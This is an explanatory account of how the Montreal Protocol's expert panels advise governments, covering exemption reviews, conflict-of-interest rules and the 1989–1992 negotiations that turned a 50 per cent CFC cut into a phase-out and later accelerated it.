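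The parties can settle narrower technical questions more smoothly. Canada asked for an evaluation of steam plasma arc, a new way to destroy unwanted refrigerants. The committee on medical uses and chemicals found that it was distinct from the methods already approved, and said the parties "may wish to consider" approving it. Canada then wrote a draft decision itself and presented it in July. American delegates asked how thoroughly the process destroyed the gases and whether anyone was using it yet. They learned that it destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of the gases but was hardly in use. The American and Australian delegates supported the draft, the working group forwarded it, and the parties approved the technology in November.

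### Options and recommendations

The phrase "may wish to consider" reflects the technology panel's terms of reference, under which the panel does not recommend policy or judge the merits of national regulations. It can make technical recommendations only when the parties specifically ask for them. Governments drew much the same line in 1989, when the four panels' terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, left it to a working group of the parties to combine the reports and prepare recommendations on the treaty's limits.

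The 1989 draft synthesis gave that working group five options. The first was to keep the treaty as it stood. The other four would phase out CFCs by 2000, but differed in their limits on two solvents and their assumptions about the chemicals that would replace CFCs. For each option, the draft described how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain in 2050, whether the technology existed, and what the economic effects would be for developed and developing countries.

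Recommending one option, rather than presenting several, also requires a judgement about what matters most. With halons, for example, the experts thought that users could give up most consumption, but they knew of no substitute with equivalent properties for the most demanding uses. Governments could allow those uses and accept the damage to the ozone layer, or end them and accept a greater risk of fire. An atmospheric chemist can estimate the first harm and a fire engineer the second, but neither has special authority to say which one a country should accept.

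The separation also helps in negotiations. A government that opposes a phase-out because of the cost can say so without disputing the chemistry. Scientists have less reason to exaggerate or play down a finding if they are not also defending a policy.

But whoever chooses the options shapes the decision. The 1989 draft included four alternatives to the existing treaty, all of them complete CFC phase-outs. A delegate who preferred an 85 per cent cut, with permanent exceptions for refrigeration, would have found no chlorine forecast for it. The experts had a scientific reason for considering only phase-outs, because they had concluded that almost anything less would keep chlorine from falling below its 1989 level. Still, the draft made the existing treaty look like the only alternative to a phase-out.

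The draft also overstepped in places by recommending policy, as when it "strongly recommended" that countries report and monitor several chemicals the treaty did not yet cover. But most of its firmest statements were conditional, such as that chlorine would have to return to its early-1970s level if governments wanted the Antarctic ozone hole to close. Such advice can be very forceful and still let governments choose the goal.

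The technology panel came closer to giving policy advice in July 2026, when it discussed PFAS, a broad class of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that includes some of the treaty's controlled gases and their substitutes. The panel told delegates that the public wrongly assumed all PFAS were as harmful as the two best-known ones, and argued for more consistent regulation across countries. When the European Union, which was preparing its own PFAS proposal, questioned the panel about this, the panel answered that it was always "policy neutral". That answer is hard to reconcile with a call for regulators to align their rules, even if the chemistry behind the call was sound.

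### Judging requests for exemptions

The technology panel has a stronger role in deciding who may keep using a chemical after its phase-out date, a question on which the parties do want recommendations. A government that wants an exemption applies each January, and one of the committees reviews the application against criteria the parties have adopted.

The criteria depend on the chemical. For CFCs, halons and most others, a use must be "essential", meaning necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a soil pesticide, the use must be "critical", meaning that going without it would cause a significant market disruption. Both tests also require that there be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. The methyl bromide test is easier to pass, since losing the pesticide can disrupt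 the market for a crop such as strawberries without putting anyone's health at risk.

The methyl bromide committee publishes its first recommendations around May. Delegates discuss them at the working group, the applicants respond, and the committee issues final recommendations before the parties decide at the end of the year. A government that misses the January deadline normally has to wait until the following year, although emergencies have a separate procedure.

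This gives a committee of about 20 people considerable power over particular industries. It is also where assessment is hardest to separate from decision-making. To say that an alternative is not "economically feasible", the experts need some idea of how much extra cost a farmer can reasonably bear, which is partly a policy question. The parties keep the final vote, but few delegates can check a claim about soil pests themselves.

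The fire suppression committee may soon have difficult applications of its own to review. Aircraft now in production will rely on halon-1301 for at least 50 years, and the committee expects the available supply to run out around 2035, give or take four years. It has suggested that the parties reconsider before then how they handle essential-use requests.

### Can industry experts judge their own sector?

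The committees include people from industry as well as from governments and universities. An engineer whose employer sells or depends on a chemical may be slow to agree that it can be replaced. Delegates still raise this concern. When the parties were preparing the 2025 request on the fund, Kuwait warned them about conflicts of interest and bias in the task force.

The case for including industry is that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Electronics manufacturers, for example, are the first to find out whether a water-based cleaner leaves residue on a circuit board, and they may not publish the answer. Some companies also have a commercial reason to oppose delay. A company that has invested in a substitute gains if the committee finds that the old chemical is no longer needed. If a committee includes both companies that favour delay and companies that oppose it, each group has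 a reason to challenge the other's claims.

The panel's rules rely mainly on disclosure and do not try to exclude people with interests. Every member must declare potential conflicts each year, along with the source of any funding for their panel work, and must report significant changes within 30 days. The interests to declare include patents, shares, jobs and consultancies, research grants, and significant advice to a government on carrying out the treaty. Members who withhold something as commercially confidential must say so and stay out of all discussions on related topics.

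An interest counts as a conflict if a reasonable person would think it significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count, and neither do past interests that can no longer affect the work. A member with a conflict may have to leave the discussion, or may take part in it but not in the decision.

Panel members mostly enforce the rules on one another. If informal talks and mediation fail, the panel can exclude a member from a topic only by a three-quarters majority of the other members. On a panel of 19, that means 14 of the other 18, so five members can block an exclusion. Dismissing a member altogether takes only a two-thirds majority, or 13 of 19, though the dismissed member can appeal to the parties. A body of senior officers of the parties' meetings can help with disputes, but it meets only when needed and can only give advice.

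These rules seem better suited to exposing hidden shareholdings than to correcting a shared outlook. If everyone on a committee has spent their career working with the same family of chemicals, they may all underestimate an unfamiliar alternative even if none of them has a conflict of interest to declare. Closed meetings make this harder for outsiders to notice.

The early record gives some idea of how serious the problem was. In 1989 the technology experts thought that countries could cut CFC use by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000. By the next round of reports, before the Copenhagen meeting of 1992, they thought a virtual phase-out was possible between 1995 and 1997. Albritton and Kuijpers add that many multinational companies were moving much faster than the treaty required. If the industry members were trying to protect CFCs, they had little success. The first estimate was too cautious, perhaps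 because the experts were slightly attached to existing technology. But honest engineers who counted only the substitutes they had already seen working could have made the same estimate, and the 1989 draft itself warned that an analysis based on current technology might overestimate the costs.

### Unpaid experts and the reorganisation of 2026

Today's panels have the more practical problem of finding enough people with enough time. The technology panel has 19 members, and more than 150 volunteers serve on it and its five committees. The panel meets online at least once a month and in person three times a year, and some committee co-chairs talk every week. Between the meetings of November 2025 and November 2026, it had to produce its annual progress report, two estimates for the fund and, with the science panel, an update on a discrepancy in emissions of the greenhouse gas HFC-23. It was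 also working on the next four-yearly assessment, and the parties had asked for a study of unwanted refrigerants by 2027.

The committees' work has grown because the treaty now covers more chemicals. Developing countries are finishing their phase-out of HCFCs while they start to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, so the committees must follow both sets of chemicals and their substitutes. The refrigeration committee and the committee on medical uses and chemicals each have about 40 members, twice the recommended number, and each already works as two subcommittees.

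Many of the experts have served for well over a decade, and the panel expects some to leave once the current assessment ends. Replacing them is hard. The secretariat pays travel costs for members from developing countries, but it can only occasionally help the others, who report difficulty getting money from their governments. Experts without government funding need their employers to pay instead. Companies with a product at stake have the strongest reason to do so, so a shortage of public money could make the conflict-of-interest problem worse.

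Governments have discussed reorganising the committees since 2010. At the July 2026 session, the United Kingdom and the European Union wanted to split the committee on medical uses and chemicals in two, but did not want to split the refrigeration committee. The panel had asked the committees themselves whether they needed restructuring, and the refrigeration committee thought it was "working extremely well". The panel admitted to the United States that the committees' answers might be biased.

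In July, the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* described a decision that year as unlikely, but in November the parties agreed in Kigali to restructure the committee on medical uses and chemicals. The foams and methyl bromide committees will normally report only every two years, and some technical meetings will take place in person less often. This should free some of the volunteers' time, and the parties can still ask for a report sooner.

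The parties also decided to shorten the working group's 2027 session from five days to four, as a trial, and to have the technology panel present its progress report online. These changes save money but may leave delegates less time to question the experts in person. Delegates found the weak assumptions in the funding estimate through such questioning in July.

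## How did a 50 per cent cut become a phase-out in London in 1990?

In May 1989, four months after the treaty entered into force, governments promised to phase out CFCs. The first assessment panels did not have a joint draft ready until nearly three months later, so their reports did not start the move from a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out. The reports mattered over the following year, when negotiators had to turn that short promise into limits for each chemical and each year, and decide who would pay.

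### The promise in Helsinki

By the spring of 1989, while the panels set up in The Hague were still working, many governments had abandoned the 50 per cent target. Britain hosted a conference for 123 countries that March, and its chairman reported general acceptance that production and consumption of CFCs and halons would have to end.

The parties held their first meeting in Helsinki in early May. UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1989) summarises two briefings given there. The first came from Robert Watson, the American scientist who co-chaired the science panel. Watson explained that, since 1987, researchers had established that CFCs and halons were a primary cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. In winter, a ring of winds isolates the air over the pole, and this air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on these clouds convert inactive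 chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. The air contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, most of it man-made. Even if every country met the 1987 limits, the level would pass 6 parts per billion within a few decades, and the hole could never close.

Eileen Claussen, an American official, then compared several ways of strengthening the treaty by how much chlorine each would leave in the air. A complete CFC phase-out would slow the rise in chlorine but not stop it. To return to the 1985 level, governments would need nearly every available measure, including a preference for the least harmful substitutes and controls on carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, the two solvents missing from the 1987 list.

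Most delegations supported a cut of at least 85 per cent in CFCs, and several wanted a total phase-out. More than 80 governments, many of them not yet parties, then agreed in UNEP's *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (1989) to end production and consumption of the five CFCs "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000". They also agreed to phase out halons and reduce other ozone-depleting chemicals as soon as feasible, and to look for ways of funding the change in developing countries.

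The head of the Finnish delegation, whose government had proposed the declaration, called it a strong statement of political intent but acknowledged it was not legally binding. East Germany said it could accept the date only on certain conditions, including that socialist countries take an equal part in developing the alternatives and that every country have unrestricted access to them.

Tolba (1989) told the delegates that recent scientific evidence had sped up their progress since Montreal, and that the public was alarmed and wanted action. The delegates had heard the evidence in Watson's briefing, before the science panel had finished its report. This process was much shorter than the one in Article 6, and it seems to have been enough to settle the goal for CFCs.

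### What the panels found

The panel chairs' draft synthesis, which UNEP circulated in late July, attributed the ozone hole mainly to man-made chlorine and bromine. Large losses over Antarctica had begun in the late 1970s, when chlorine stood at 1.5 to 2 parts per billion, compared with about 3 in 1989. Even if every country complied fully with the 1987 limits, chlorine would at least double, and perhaps triple, during the next century.

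The damage had also spread beyond Antarctica. Winter ozone over the northern middle latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live, had fallen by 3 to 5 per cent since 1969, and no known natural process could explain it. Watson had put the loss at 4 to 7 per cent in May. In the Arctic, researchers had found the same disturbed chemistry as in Antarctica but no comparable loss so far.

The scientists acknowledged that the models used in the 1987 negotiations left out the reactions on polar clouds and so could not reproduce the Antarctic ozone hole. The draft warned that future ozone losses could be well above the original predictions.

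The technology panel had based its estimate of a 95 to 98 per cent cut in CFCs by 2000 on a review of each use. Foam makers, who used a quarter of the world's CFCs, could cut their use 60 to 70 per cent by 1993. Electronics and metalworking firms could stop using CFC-113 by 2000, and manufacturers could already replace CFCs in nearly all spray cans. Most of the remaining use was in equipment already in service, especially car air conditioners, and would take another five to ten years to disappear.

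Replacing CFCs depended only partly on new chemicals. The panel used industry projections and expected HCFCs to take up to 30 per cent of the existing CFC market and hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine, another 10 per cent. It expected users to replace the remaining 60 per cent by other means, such as cleaning circuit boards with water.

The cost estimates were much less precise. UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989) described the net cost of the first 50 per cent cut as low but could not estimate the cost of the rest. It found that very few of the benefits could be expressed in money, yet concluded that the benefits were "undoubtedly much greater" than the costs. This was probably right, given how much skin cancer and eye disease were at stake, but it was a judgement supported by a handful of national studies in rich countries, not a calculation that a sceptical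 finance ministry could check.

### Five options compared by their chlorine

The panel chairs compared policies mainly by their effect on chlorine levels in the atmosphere. Scientists can calculate future chlorine fairly reliably from emissions and the lifetimes of the gases, whereas forecasts of ozone loss depended on models that had just failed over Antarctica. There was also a natural target for chlorine, because the ozone hole had appeared at 1.5 to 2 parts per billion and would presumably close if chlorine fell back below that level.

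The draft gave these forecasts for its five options:

| Option | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) | Predicted ozone loss at high latitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the 1987 limits | About 8 | 7 to 11% |
| 2. Phase out CFCs, with no limit on methyl chloroform | About 6 | 4 to 6% |
| 3. Phase out CFCs and freeze methyl chloroform | About 4.5 | Up to 4% |
| 4. Phase out CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | About 3.5 | Up to about 3% |
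| 5. As option 4, with fewer and milder HCFCs as substitutes | Slightly below 3 | Not modelled |

The losses in the last column leave out the cloud reactions, so they are probably too low near the poles. All five options assume that every country takes part.

Delegates could estimate the effect of each measure by subtracting one row from the next. Phasing out CFCs lowered the 2050 figure by about 2 parts per billion. Freezing methyl chloroform lowered it by a further 1.5, a surprisingly large reduction for a solvent with an ozone-depleting potential of only about 0.1. The reduction was this large because the experts assumed that, without limits, methyl chloroform emissions would grow by 3 per cent a year from 1986 to 2050, reaching about 6.6 times their starting level. A freeze prevented that growth. If demand for the solvent had been going to level off anyway, the freeze would have had much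 less effect.

The table also made it hard to defend a treaty that covered only CFCs and halons. A government could keep the Helsinki promise in full and still see chlorine double. Even option 5 would not bring the chlorine level below 2 parts per billion until after 2100.

### Nairobi: governments edit the evidence

The working group met in Nairobi from 28 August to 5 September 1989. It was short of time because the six-month rule required the secretariat to send out any proposals for London before the end of December. UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) asked delegates to settle the proposals at this session.

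Tolba, the head of UNEP, opened with a plan that was slower than the Helsinki Declaration. Production of the five CFCs would end by 2000, but consumption would fall by only 95 per cent by then and would continue until 2005. The plan was slower because it almost exactly followed the estimate of the technology panel, which was cautious about old equipment. Several delegations wanted a faster schedule, and many pointed out that their governments had already agreed to 2000.

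Delegates then went through the draft synthesis point by point. According to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), the chairman allowed only changes that had a basis in the panels' own reports, but the group still altered the text considerably. The "options" became "example scenarios" and moved to an appendix, with a note that they had been derived from the panels' findings, not taken directly from the reports. The estimate of 95–98 per cent for CFCs became "at least 95 per cent", and the estimate of a virtual phase-out for methyl chloroform became at least 90 per cent.

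The new version was more open about the experts' disagreement over a timetable for halons. Most thought that better conservation and other kinds of fire protection would allow a complete phase-out by 2005. Some would support no more than a 60 per cent cut within five years unless new chemicals appeared, and others thought it was too early to set any schedule.

Some developing countries objected to the synthesis more broadly. They had not had time to study the full reports, and they complained that only two experts from developing countries had taken part in the economic panel. Their main objection was to the word "feasible". Substitutes cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so nobody would make them commercially unless governments restricted the cheaper product. These delegations thought the panel had shown that a phase-out was technically possible but had written as though it were also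 economical. This criticism of the text was fair, but it was also an argument for regulation. The group adopted the synthesis provisionally, leaving governments free to reopen it.

### How much difference would a few years make?

The Nairobi document also contained new calculations on timing. Scientists treated the main chlorine gases (CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and HCFC-22) as a group and modelled ending all emissions at different dates, assuming no chlorine-containing substitutes.

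| Emissions stop at the end of | Peak chlorine (parts per billion) | Year chlorine falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.0 | 2049 |
| 1995 for half, 2000 for the rest | 4.0 | 2057 |
| 2000 | 4.5 | 2065 |
| 2005 | 5.0 | 2081 |

Each five-year delay added about 0.5 parts per billion to the peak and about 15 years to the recovery. Methyl chloroform caused half of the increase in the peak because the world used so much of it. But it did not affect the recovery date, because it leaves the air within years. That date depended on the longer-lived CFCs and carbon tetrachloride.

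These figures were lower than earlier ones. Tolba's July note had estimated that each year's delay would add "perhaps a decade" to recovery time, and the draft synthesis had estimated five years. The new calculations imply about three. All of these estimates supported moving quickly, but a delegate weighing speed against cost would have wanted to know which to use.

The scientists also tested incomplete phase-outs, which the July draft had not done. If the world cut emissions by 90 per cent in 2000 and stopped there, chlorine would remain above 2 parts per billion until after 2150. With an 80 per cent cut, it would settle at about 3 parts per billion, its 1989 level, and the ozone hole would presumably reappear every year. This was the best argument for a complete phase-out rather than the 85 per cent cut that most delegations in Helsinki had been ready to accept.

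The parties could not choose a year from the calculations alone, because the choice also depended on cost. The panels had little to offer on cost except a warning that a phase-out in much less than ten years would force companies to scrap plant early. A 2000 deadline would give companies ten years from the London meeting, and a 1997 deadline only seven.

### Who wanted to go faster

The Bureau, a group of five officers elected by the parties, reviewed the Nairobi proposals in late September. UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) reproduces the Bureau's recommendation to cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1994 or 1995 and by 85 per cent by 1998, and to end them by 2000. The schedule the parties adopted nine months later differs only in setting the second step a year earlier, so most of the bargaining over CFCs was probably finished by that autumn.

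Some governments pressed for more. In 1987 the European Community had offered a cut of 20 per cent. By June 1990 it wanted CFCs halved by 1991–92, cut by 85 per cent by 1995–96 and gone by 1997, "or at least before 2000", according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. It proposed smaller cuts for methyl chloroform, of 25 per cent by 1994 and 50 per cent by 2000.

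Some delegations objected to a fast timetable, for several reasons. In Nairobi, several delegations said they could meet a final date but not the interim steps, which would be difficult for centrally planned economies and for countries that had already made large cuts before 1986. One delegation worried about halons in nuclear power stations and submarines. On methyl chloroform, the proposals ranged from stopping production in 1992 to waiting for further studies.

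At the London meeting in June 1990, many developed countries still wanted to phase out CFCs by 1997, but the meeting did not adopt that date. Thirteen of these countries then announced in UNEP's *Declaration on chlorofluorocarbons (1990)* that they would meet it on their own. They included West Germany, Canada and Australia, but not the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union or the host, Britain.

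The choice between 1997 and 2000 mattered less than it seemed, because the parties agreed to an 85 per cent cut from 1997 anyway. The dispute was over the remaining 15 per cent of 1986 consumption for three years, or 0.45 of one year's consumption. If each year of full emissions adds about three years to recovery time, the later date added less than a year and a half. The early steps mattered more. One observer group told the meeting that Tolba's proposals would allow 5.5 million tonnes of further CFC production, and the Community's only about 2 million. The adopted schedule allowed nearly six years' worth of 1986 consumption between the meeting and 2000. With world emissions of about a million tonnes a year, that is close to the 5.5 million tonnes estimated for Tolba's proposals.

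### What the parties agreed in London

Representatives of 54 parties and 42 other states attended the meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The parties used both legal routes, adjustment and amendment.

| Chemical | Route | Cuts for developed countries | What the panels thought feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five CFCs of 1987 | Adjustment | 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997, 100% in 2000 | At least 95% by 2000 |
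| The three halons | Adjustment | 50% in 1995, 100% in 2000, except essential uses | No agreement; most experts said 100% by 2005 |
| Ten other CFCs | Amendment | 20% in 1993, 85% in 1997, 100% in 2000 | No separate estimate |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Amendment | 85% in 1995, 100% in 2000 | 100% by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | Amendment | Freeze in 1993, then 30% in 1995, 70% in 2000, 100% in 2005 | At least 90% by 2000 |

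Countries measure the adjusted cuts against 1986 levels and the other cuts against 1989 levels. The parties kept the ten-year delay for developing countries and the extra production allowance for producers that supply them.

The parties went beyond the panels' estimates for CFCs and halons, though they allowed an exemption for halon uses that had no adequate alternative. For methyl chloroform, they stopped well short of what the experts thought possible. The chemistry gives some support for this leniency, since a delay would not postpone the date when the ozone hole closes. But a delay would raise chlorine levels in the meantime, when the risk of new ozone losses was greatest.

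The new CFC schedule was looser than the old one from July 1993 to the end of 1994. The 1987 text required a 20 per cent cut from July 1993, but the adjustments, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), removed that step and let developed countries consume as much as in 1986 until the end of 1994. From July 1991 to the end of 1999, the old schedule would have allowed a country 6.75 times its annual 1986 consumption in total, and the new one allowed 4.95 times, about a quarter less. The larger reduction came from 2000, when the old limits would have permitted half the 1986 level every year indefinitely.

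Controlling the ten extra CFCs closed a loophole. Few companies made them, but a manufacturer could have switched to one of them to escape the limits on the original five. In Nairobi, the legal drafters had asked whether the parties could add carbon tetrachloride by adjustment, which would be quicker. In London, the parties added it by amendment, as they did the other new chemicals. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991. The amendment could not take effect before January 1992, and then only if at least 20 parties had ratified it.

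The amendment treated HCFCs most lightly, listing them as "transitional substances" on which countries had to report data, but setting no limits. Tolba had asked for strict guidelines on using these substitutes and a commitment to phase them out. The parties had a reason to be lenient, since the panels considered HCFCs essential for giving up CFCs quickly, especially in refrigeration and insulating foam. But options 4 and 5 differed only in the amount and kind of HCFCs, so delegates knew that these chemicals could determine whether chlorine fell below its 1989 level by 2050.

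The parties wrote into the CFC adjustment that they would review the situation in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule".

### Why developing countries wanted money first

None of these calculations would hold if China and India stayed outside the treaty. Tolba reminded the London meeting that two of the industrialising countries that had not joined held over a third of the world's people. Developing countries that joined were allowed 0.3 kilograms per head a year. At that rate, roughly four billion people could consume 1.2 million tonnes a year, more than the whole world was then emitting. The science panel pointed this out in Nairobi, and several developing countries replied that nobody was likely to use so much.

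The scientists had also calculated what would happen if developing countries finished 15 years after everyone else. If these countries accounted for 10 per cent of emissions in 2000, the recovery would be delayed by five years, and at 20 per cent, by ten. A grace period was therefore acceptable as long as their share stayed small, and it would stay small only if they could build their refrigerators and factories without CFCs.

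Developing countries saw little reason to pay for that themselves. They would have to buy costlier chemicals, new machinery and patent licences to solve a problem that others had caused, and several were already struggling with debt. Tolba told a separate meeting on finance in August 1989 that they hesitated to ratify because they lacked money. In his July note, he had appealed to the donors' self-interest by arguing that the worst effects of ozone loss would fall on the richer North.

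The finance meeting agreed that donors would cover *incremental costs*, meaning the extra expense of switching away from the controlled chemicals (UNEP, *Final Report*, 1989). This principle shaped the eventual fund. If a refrigerator factory must spend $3 million on a new production line but would have spent $1 million on replacing its old one anyway, the incremental cost is $2 million. Delegates listed costs that might count, including patents, retraining and scrapping existing plants. They also generally agreed that only parties should receive money, which gave other countries a reason to join.

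Delegations disagreed about who should hold the money. Many developing countries wanted a separate trust fund run by UNEP, with legally binding contributions from donors. They feared that an existing lender such as the World Bank would give ozone projects low priority, and that donors would take the money out of their ordinary aid. Several other delegations preferred to look first at existing institutions and wanted country studies of the costs.

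The parties created the Multilateral Fund through the London amendment, and it gave each side part of what it wanted. The text published by the Ozone Secretariat requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" and makes contributions additional to other aid. Developed countries pay according to the United Nations budget scale. Some delegations had preferred to charge each country by its 1986 consumption of the chemicals, in line with the principle that the polluter pays. An executive committee with balanced membership from developed and developing countries supervises the spending, and the World Bank, UNEP and the UN Development Programme help carry it out.

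One "major potential contributor", probably the United States, had agreed to the fund on condition that it create no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations. The amendment therefore states that the fund is without prejudice to future arrangements on other environmental issues. Governments were preparing to negotiate a climate treaty, which could involve far larger sums.

The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that the fund was to have as much as $240 million in its first three years. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the protocol.

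Developing countries got less on technology. Some had wanted it free of charge, but companies owned most of the patents, and developed countries said they could not guarantee its transfer. One delegate said that the same governments were able to write laws against exporting the harmful technology. The amendment requires each party to take "every practicable step" to see that substitutes reach developing countries quickly and on "fair and most favourable conditions".

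The amendment also states that developing countries' ability to comply with the limits "will depend upon" the funding and the transfer of technology. A developing country that has done everything practicable and still cannot meet a limit because this help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The treaty's procedure for dealing with breaches then stops for that country until the next Meeting of the Parties, which decides what to do. If the parties cannot reach consensus, the decision needs a majority in each group of countries, as an adjustment does. Developing countries could therefore block a decision against one of their members, but needed the donors' agreement to excuse that member.

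## Why were the dates moved again in Copenhagen, and what followed?

In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties moved the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996, and the end of halon production from 2000 to 1994. The parties had adopted the London schedule less than two and a half years before. Since then, researchers had found ozone loss in more places and seasons, and manufacturers had replaced CFCs faster than the panels had predicted.

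### What the panels found in 1991

The parties had asked in London for new assessments, and the panel chairs finished a joint summary in November 1991. Until then, the clearest evidence of ozone loss outside the polar regions came from the northern winter. UNEP's *Synthesis of the reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) contains the first evidence of significant losses in spring and summer as well, in both hemispheres but not in the tropics. At 45 degrees north, the latitude of Milan and Minneapolis, summer ozone had fallen by about 3.5 per cent since 1979. Summer losses are worse for health because the sun is higher and people spend more time outdoors. The effects panel estimated that a lasting 10 per cent loss would cause 26 per cent more non-melanoma skin cancers.

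The scientists could explain part of the decline. Tiny droplets of sulfuric acid are present throughout the stratosphere, and chlorine reacts on them somewhat as it does on polar clouds. Models that included these reactions predicted two to three times as much ozone loss at middle latitudes as older models did. They reproduced most of the observed summer decline but only about half of the winter decline.

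The forecast was also bad. Even if every country followed the London schedule, chlorine would rise from about 3.4 parts per billion to 4.1 around the year 2000. The middle latitudes would lose about as much ozone in the 1990s as they had in the 1980s.

The technology panel reported that world CFC consumption was already 40 per cent below its 1986 level, and that developed countries were on course to halve theirs in 1992, three years early. It now thought a virtual phase-out was feasible between 1995 and 1997. It warned that moving the CFC deadline from 2000 to 1997 could cost several billion dollars, mainly because owners would have to replace or refit cooling equipment early, and that an even earlier date would cost disproportionately more. The panel still had too little data for a full comparison of costs and benefits, but it argued that stricter limits were now justified because costs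 had fallen since 1989 and the known damage had grown. This was a good argument for an earlier deadline, but governments could not use it to work out the exact date.

The chairs again compared the options by the chlorine levels they would produce. This time they also measured long-term exposure by adding up, year by year, how far chlorine exceeded 3 parts per billion, its level in about 1985. Ten years at 3.5 parts per billion would count as 5.

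| Option | Peak chlorine (parts per billion) | Year chlorine falls to 2 | Total excess above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the London limits | 4.12 | 2066 | 31.4 |
| End CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride three years earlier | 3.92 | 2059 | 20.7 |
| End methyl chloroform in 1996 | 4.07 | 2065 | 28.8 |
| Do both | 3.87 | 2059 | 18.1 |
| Do both and limit HCFCs | 3.87 | 2052 | 14.9 |
| Also halve the ten-year delay for developing countries | 3.87 | 2050 | 13.8 |

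All the measures together lowered the peak in chlorine by only 6 per cent, because so much was already in the air, but they cut the total excess by more than half. Limits on HCFCs brought the recovery forward by seven years, which was a strong reason to control these chemicals, which the parties had left almost unrestricted in London.

### Why governments did not wait four years

Reviews must take place at least every four years, and in London the parties had already set the next one for 1992. In June 1991, before the new assessments were ready, they asked the technology panel to examine a phase-out by 1997. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1992), governments put forward their proposals in April 1992 and planned to discuss them in detail in July.

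Large producers were also changing their own policies. In February 1992, NASA scientists reported unusually high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over northern latitudes. Within days, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end most CFC production by the end of 1995, and the European Community soon agreed on a similar date. No Arctic ozone hole opened that spring, but by the time the parties considered the new deadline in November, some of the largest producers had already accepted it.

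Robert Watson, who presented the panels' findings in Copenhagen, told delegates that ozone depletion was significantly more serious than in 1990. According to Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992), the alarming data pushed them towards earlier dates. The data probably would not have been enough without the progress on substitutes. In UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992), Watson also says the phase-out was running about three years ahead of the London schedule.

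### The new dates

The table shows the cuts developed countries had to make at each stage. The Copenhagen dates come from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) and, for the two solvents, from the British Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993).

| Chemical | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs | 20% in July 1993, 50% in July 1998 | 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997, 100% in 2000 | 75% in 1994, 100% in 1996 |
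| The three halons | Freeze in 1992 | 50% in 1995, 100% in 2000 | 100% in 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | 85% in 1995, 100% in 2000 | 85% in 1995, 100% in 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | Freeze in 1993, 30% in 1995, 70% in 2000, 100% in 2005 | 50% in 1994, 100% in 1996 |

From the start of 1994, the London schedule would have let a developed country consume CFCs totalling 2.45 times its 1986 consumption. The Copenhagen schedule allowed 0.5 times. Some of this reduction didn't lower actual consumption, since many countries were already well below their limits. For a country that had halved its consumption by 1994, the real difference was about 1.45 times its 1986 consumption.

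The halon deadline went beyond the panels' work, since the halon experts had not explicitly studied a phase-out date earlier than 1997. They had, however, estimated that existing stocks of halon-1301 might maintain fire-protection systems for up to 45 years after production stopped, so users could do without new supplies if they recycled. The adjustments took effect in September 1993, just over three months before the halon ban. If the ban had needed ratification, as the Copenhagen Amendment did, the deadline would have passed before the ban became binding.

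The deadline for methyl chloroform changed the most and was brought forward by nine years to 1996. The gas's short lifetime had been a reason for leniency in London, but Watson now emphasised that cutting short-lived gases was the best way to limit ozone loss over the next one or two decades. The new deadline lowered the chlorine peak by only 0.05 parts per billion.

Developing countries did not have to follow the faster schedule. Most of them supported it for developed countries but worried about getting affordable supplies during their own grace period. The parties agreed that any change to developing countries' London deadlines would wait for a 1995 review of funding and technology transfer. They also made the Multilateral Fund permanent and indicated that it would need $340 million to $500 million for 1994 to 1996. After the review, developing countries kept their 2010 deadline for CFCs.

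### The first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide

The Copenhagen Amendment turned HCFCs from "transitional substances" into controlled ones. Countries could not simply freeze consumption at a past level, because they needed more HCFCs to give up CFCs. UNEP's *The Copenhagen Amendment (1992)* (1992) therefore sets each developed country's cap from its 1989 consumption of both chemicals, in weighted tonnes:

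HCFC cap = 3.1% × CFC consumption in 1989 + HCFC consumption in 1989

Suppose a country consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs. From 1996, its cap was 3.1 per cent of the CFC figure plus all of the HCFC figure, or 310 + 200 = 510 weighted tonnes. The cap had to fall to 65 per cent of that level in 2004, 35 per cent in 2010, 10 per cent in 2015, 0.5 per cent in 2020 and zero in 2030.

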